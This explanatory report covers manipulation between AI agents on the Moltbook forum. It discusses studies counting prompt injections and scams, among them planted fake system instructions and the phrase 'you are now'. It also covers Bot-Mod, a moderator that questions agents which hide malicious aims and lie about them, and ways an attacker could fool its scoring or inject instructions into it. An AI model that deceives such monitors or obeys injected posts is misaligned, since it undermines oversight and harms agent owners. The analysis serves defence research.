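There is less evidence on other detectors for systems with several agents. In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, researchers manipulated a demonstration system on Amazon's Bedrock service. Bedrock's built-in filter stopped all of their attacks once they turned it on, but they did not test attacks adapted to the filter. Google now has a product called Agent Anomaly Detection, which monitors agents for tool misuse, loops and other suspicious behaviour, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google’s new agent security system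 detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*.

An operator could also scan pull requests for injections before the first agent reads them. But Liu found that a text's format can change a detector's false positive rate even when the content stays the same. Pull requests mix prose, code and test results, so a rate measured on other kinds of text may not hold for them.

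## Moltbook and the questioning of suspicious agents

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents write the posts and people may only read them. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026, and Meta now owns it. The agents belong to thousands of people, but their messages to one another are public, so outsiders without access to any operator's logs can watch bots try to manipulate other bots. Researchers have counted these attempts. They have also used imitation Moltbook agents to test whether a moderator can expose a malicious agent by questioning it.

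### Who writes the posts

Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free assistant that people install on their own computers. According to the security company Zenity, a scheduled task called a heartbeat fetches new posts every 30 minutes by default, and the agent processes them without human review. OpenClaw also lets an agent read local files, install add-ons and run commands. A hostile post can therefore reach an agent with this access within half an hour.

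Owners write text files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), one owner described giving an agent a lot of freedom during its "coffee breaks", within limits meant to protect the owner's privacy. Another wanted to see how far an agent would go with other agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that strict rules in agents' instructions changed behaviour on the site overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance.

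Moltbook can't verify that an agent wrote a given post. Since February, accounts have had to solve a disguised arithmetic problem before posting. Under sample instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent has five minutes to answer, and ten failures will suspend the account. A person can also solve the problem or have a language model do it. Accounts were also easy to steal at first. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, the security company Wiz found that the site had exposed about 1.5 million access tokens, each of which let its holder post as someone else's agent.

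Estimates of how many accounts run by themselves differ widely. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the heartbeat to detect human influence, since an agent left alone posts at regular intervals and a person who steps in makes them irregular. It estimates that people may influence a majority of the active accounts. When the site returned after a 44-hour shutdown, accounts with signs of human influence made up 87.7% of the first to reconnect, which suggests that the method detects a real difference between accounts. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people steered only 15–20% of active posters, but this approach could easily miss owners who disclosed nothing.

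### Counting the attempts at manipulation

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a report from a security company, gives the most careful count. Its researchers had a language model classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. The model labelled 18.28% as harmful, but most of those were in the category for manipulative rhetoric, where human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. It labelled 3,378 posts, or 1.48%, as malicious, and a security expert checked posts with this label. The malicious posts included scams, attempts to steal passwords and keys, and commands that would install hostile software. In one post, an agent complained that its owner kept sharing secret keys, then asked other agents what theirs were.

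The 1.48% includes ordinary scams and may leave out many injections, so it is not a rate of prompt injection. On 31 January, two accounts with similar names posted 1,884 messages containing fake system instructions to upvote posts and follow accounts. These messages made up 0.8% of all posts in the study. The largest cluster of malicious posts contained only about 207, so most of the campaign apparently ended up in another category.

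*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) reports a much higher figure of 13,799 injections among 137,014 posts and comments, or 10.07%. But Keane identified them with a keyword search, which he had calibrated on 500 items reviewed by hand. Phrases such as "you are now" can appear in harmless posts, and an agent warning others about a jailbreak may quote its wording. Keane also counted embedded marketing as injection. In his first collection, of 47,735 items, he classed only 168 (0.4%) as direct commands.

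That first collection also has an arithmetic problem. Keane reports a rate of 18.85%, but his 4,209 injections are only 8.8% of the items. He attributes the apparent fall from 18.85% to 10.07% to one very active account that had distorted the early sample, but with the corrected figure of 8.8% there is no fall. His 10.07% is best read as the share of items that matched a broad set of keywords.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days of posts and comments. Prompt injection made up only 3.7% of the attacks identified in the study, while social engineering (manipulation by persuasion or deceit) made up 31.9%. A detector that looks for text in the form of a prompt injection would miss much of the social engineering.

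### Whether any agent obeyed

None of these counts shows that an attack worked. 10a Labs did not try to measure what agents did after reading a post, and Keane counted only text. Zhang and colleagues found that hostile posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones, but engagement is a weak measure of influence on this site. The Decoder reports that the same posts stayed at the top for more than 17 days, so agents commented on them repeatedly as their heartbeats brought them back.

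The best evidence comes from Zenity Labs, Zenity's research team, which put links in posts and mapped the agents that followed them. A stranger's post can therefore make an agent contact an address the stranger chose. Contacting an address still falls far short of handing over a key or running a hostile command. Software can also fetch a link without understanding the text around it, as with the planted addresses described earlier.

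### A moderator that asks questions

*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers posts that look harmless. It assumes that an ordinary filter has already removed the openly harmful ones, and that some of the agents behind the remaining posts have instructions to pursue a hidden aim while sounding innocent. The moderator can see the post and the community where it appeared, but not the agent's instructions or the name of its model.

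The researchers' system, Bot-Mod, considers five possible aims: genuine participation, covert advertising, pushing a political or ideological position, spam, and elicitation (getting others to reveal information or perform actions). The researchers based the list on behaviour in seven Moltbook communities.

Bot-Mod asks up to three questions in a fixed order, each using a technique from research on interviewing people who may be lying:

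1. An unexpected question about process, such as how the agent chose where to post and what it did next.
2. A request for details that someone could check, such as the links it has shared and the threads it put them in.
3. A confident claim that the agent is serving a goal outside the discussion, which it may correct.

For each technique, the software picks one of four prepared wordings at random, so an agent can't memorise an answer to a known question. The choice doesn't depend on what the agent has said so far. These prepared questions improved the results much more than questions that a language model wrote during the conversation.

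### How an answer changes the verdict

Bot-Mod measures how well each of the five aims would explain the words the agent used, rather than taking the more obvious approach of having a language model judge whether the answers sound honest. The software tells the moderator's own model to play an agent with one of the aims, supplies the real answer, and records the probability that the model gives to each token. It repeats this for each aim.

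Let ℓ(*t*) be the average log-probability per token if the aim is *t*, and μ(*t*) the average for typical answers to the same kind of question. If *P*ₖ₋₁(*t*) is the probability of the aim before answer *k*, the new probability is

*P*ₖ(*t*) ∝ *P*ₖ₋₁(*t*) exp(β[ℓ(*t*) − μ(*t*)]).

The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The software subtracts μ(*t*) because some aims make almost any answer look more probable. The researchers used training data to set β, the weight of the evidence, to 15.4. The model estimates the starting probabilities from the post alone.

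The software stops questioning an agent when the probability of either genuine participation or the four malicious aims combined reaches 98%, or after the agent's third answer. It then flags the agent if the malicious aims have a combined probability of at least 50%.

Suppose an agent has secret instructions to run up costs for other agents' owners, one of the harms that Al-Lawati and colleagues consider. It posts in a programming community that its answers improved after it began checking every fact with ten separate web searches, and it invites other agents to try this for a day and report back. Each search costs their owners money, but the advice is plausible and a filter would not flag it.

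The moderator asks how the agent decided where to post. The agent replies that it looked for the threads with the most active agents, then went back to count how many had adopted the routine. It doesn't mention any interest in programming. The moderator then asks which tools it has recommended and where. The agent lists twelve threads, including one about writing poems and one about adding two numbers, in which it recommended the same ten searches.

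In the table, the scores are invented values of ℓ(*t*) − μ(*t*), and the other three malicious aims share a row.

| Aim | After the post | Score, first answer | After first answer | Score, second answer | After second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine participation | 70% | −0.05 | 35% | −0.14 | 1.8% |
| Elicitation | 12% | 0.08 | 45% | 0.10 | 89.8% |
| Other malicious aims | 18% | 0 | 20% | 0 | 8.4% |

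The first answer multiplies the odds of elicitation against genuine participation by exp(15.4 × 0.13), or about 7.4. After the second, the combined probability of the malicious aims is 98.2%, so the moderator stops and flags the agent. In the researchers' tests, only about a fifth of the interrogations reached 98% either way.

### Results by number of questions

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested the method on artificial agents. GPT-5 wrote instructions for agents with harmless or hidden aims. Three small open models played the agents, writing original posts and replies to real Moltbook posts. One test used the seven communities from the training data (1,890 items), and another used six new communities (2,196 items).

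The main score combines the F1 for recognising malicious agents with a smaller contribution for naming the right aim. This is how it rose with the number of questions:

| Questions asked | Familiar communities | New communities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 0.604 |
| Process | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Process and checkable details | 0.683 | 0.649 |
| All three | 0.736 | 0.684 |

Of the three questions, the request for checkable details contributed least, and leaving it out made almost no difference. One possible reason is that Bot-Mod scores only the wording of the answer and never compares it with the site's records. In the invented example, a moderator could look up the twelve threads instead of relying on probabilities.

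Questions helped more with comments than with posts, presumably because comments are less than half as long and reveal less by themselves.

The next table compares Bot-Mod with other methods that used the same moderator model, and with BERT, which the researchers trained on the posts and comments. AgentXposed is an earlier system in which a model writes the questions and looks for shifts in the agent's apparent personality.

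| Method | Recall, familiar | False positives, familiar | Recall, new | False positives, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text only | 50% | 5.5% | 54% | 9.2% |
| BERT reads the text only | 55% | 9.6% | 42% | 8.9% |
| AgentXposed | 47% | 23.9% | 48% | 25.4% |
| Model judges the answers to Bot-Mod's questions | 64% | 14.0% | 70% | 15.4% |
| Bot-Mod | 67% | 9.1% | 58% | 7.0% |

Good questions account for most of the improvement, as Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge. In new communities, a model that simply judged the answers caught more malicious agents than Bot-Mod, although it wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. Bot-Mod, which the researchers hadn't adjusted for this test, also did best on simulated LinkedIn conversations in which attackers posed as recruiters or journalists, with an F1 of 0.87 against 0.80 for AgentXposed.

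The low false positive rate depends on the moderator's model. Bot-Mod flagged 27% of harmless agents in familiar communities when it used Llama 3.1 instead of Qwen3, and 35% when it used Mistral 7B.

About 43% of the items in the familiar test came from malicious agents. If the share were 1.48%, the rate of malicious posts that 10a Labs found, Bot-Mod's precision would fall from 85% to about 10%. That precision is enough to justify holding a post for review, but hardly enough to justify banning an account.

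### Agents that lie

A malicious agent has good reason to lie. Al-Lawati and colleagues tested the simplest form of deception by instructing the agent to act harmless if a moderator questioned it. Bot-Mod's recall rose slightly, from 67.2% to 70.6% in familiar communities and from 58.2% to 62.6% in new ones. The researchers explain that an agent that insists on its innocence no longer answers like a genuine participant. The model that judged the answers, however, lost 11 to 13 percentage points because it accepted the denials as true.

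This is encouraging, but adding one sentence is a weak attack. An attacker who knew the method could run a similar open model, score several draft answers, and send the one that best fits genuine participation. The researchers leave stronger attackers to future work. People can also post through their agents' accounts, so a person could answer the questions instead, and the study includes no human answers.

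### Agents that don't know their purpose

In the invented example, the agent's instructions included the real aim. A more careful owner could tell the agent only that repeated searches improve accuracy and that it should share this advice widely. The agent would not have been told the real aim, so it would answer questions about its motives as a genuine participant would. Those questions could not reveal what the owner wants, but the agent's record across many threads might, as might a link between the owner and the company that sells the searches.

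The tests don't cover this case, because every malicious agent in them had its aim written into its instructions. Al-Lawati and colleagues concede that their division of agents into benign and malicious leaves out those that have harmless instructions but cause harm by accident.

They also concede that their list of aims is fixed, so Bot-Mod assigns any new malicious aim to the nearest one on the list. Wasting other agents' money already fits the list badly. The definition of elicitation includes getting others to perform actions, but the description Bot-Mod uses for scoring mentions only sensitive details such as keys and passwords.

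### Answers that attack the moderator

Every answer comes from a possible attacker, so it may contain a prompt injection aimed at the moderator. A model that reads the conversation and writes a verdict could follow an injected instruction to approve the agent. Bot-Mod's scoring is less vulnerable to this because the model writes nothing after reading the answer, and the verdict is calculated from probabilities. An attacker could still choose words that distort those probabilities. The paper reports no test of either attack.

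The moderator should only be able to ask questions and report a score. If it could also ban accounts or change posts, a successful prompt injection would give an outsider those powers, as in the attack on Google's repository.

Questioning can also teach honest agents to answer anyone who claims to be a moderator and asks about their instructions. Agents should be wary of such requests on a site where strangers ask for keys. Moltbook would have to send its questions through a channel that other accounts can't imitate, and never ask for anything secret.

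### The cost of asking

Bot-Mod used an average of 2.85 questions and about 18 calls to the moderator's model per item in familiar communities. Stopping at 90% certainty instead of 98% would cut the average number of questions to 1.81 with almost no change in how well Bot-Mod recognises malicious agents, though it would identify their aims less accurately. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, published in February, put Moltbook's total at about 12 million comments by then. Even one question per comment would be a lot at that scale, so a moderator would have to choose which agents to question.

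The delay caused by questioning may matter more than the computing it requires. The test agents answered at once, but an agent that visits every 30 minutes might need an hour and a half to answer three questions in turn. Most of the agents targeted by a malicious post could read it in that time if it were already public, but holding posts back would make honest agents wait just as long. A reasonable compromise would be to hold only posts that ask other agents to do something, such as run a command, install an add-on or call a paid tool, and to publish the rest during questioning.

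Some attacks can be stopped without questioning the agents. 10a Labs found that the two accounts behind the fake system instructions ran another campaign the same day, publishing 4,999 nearly identical posts in one minute. A limit on posts per account would have stopped almost all of them.
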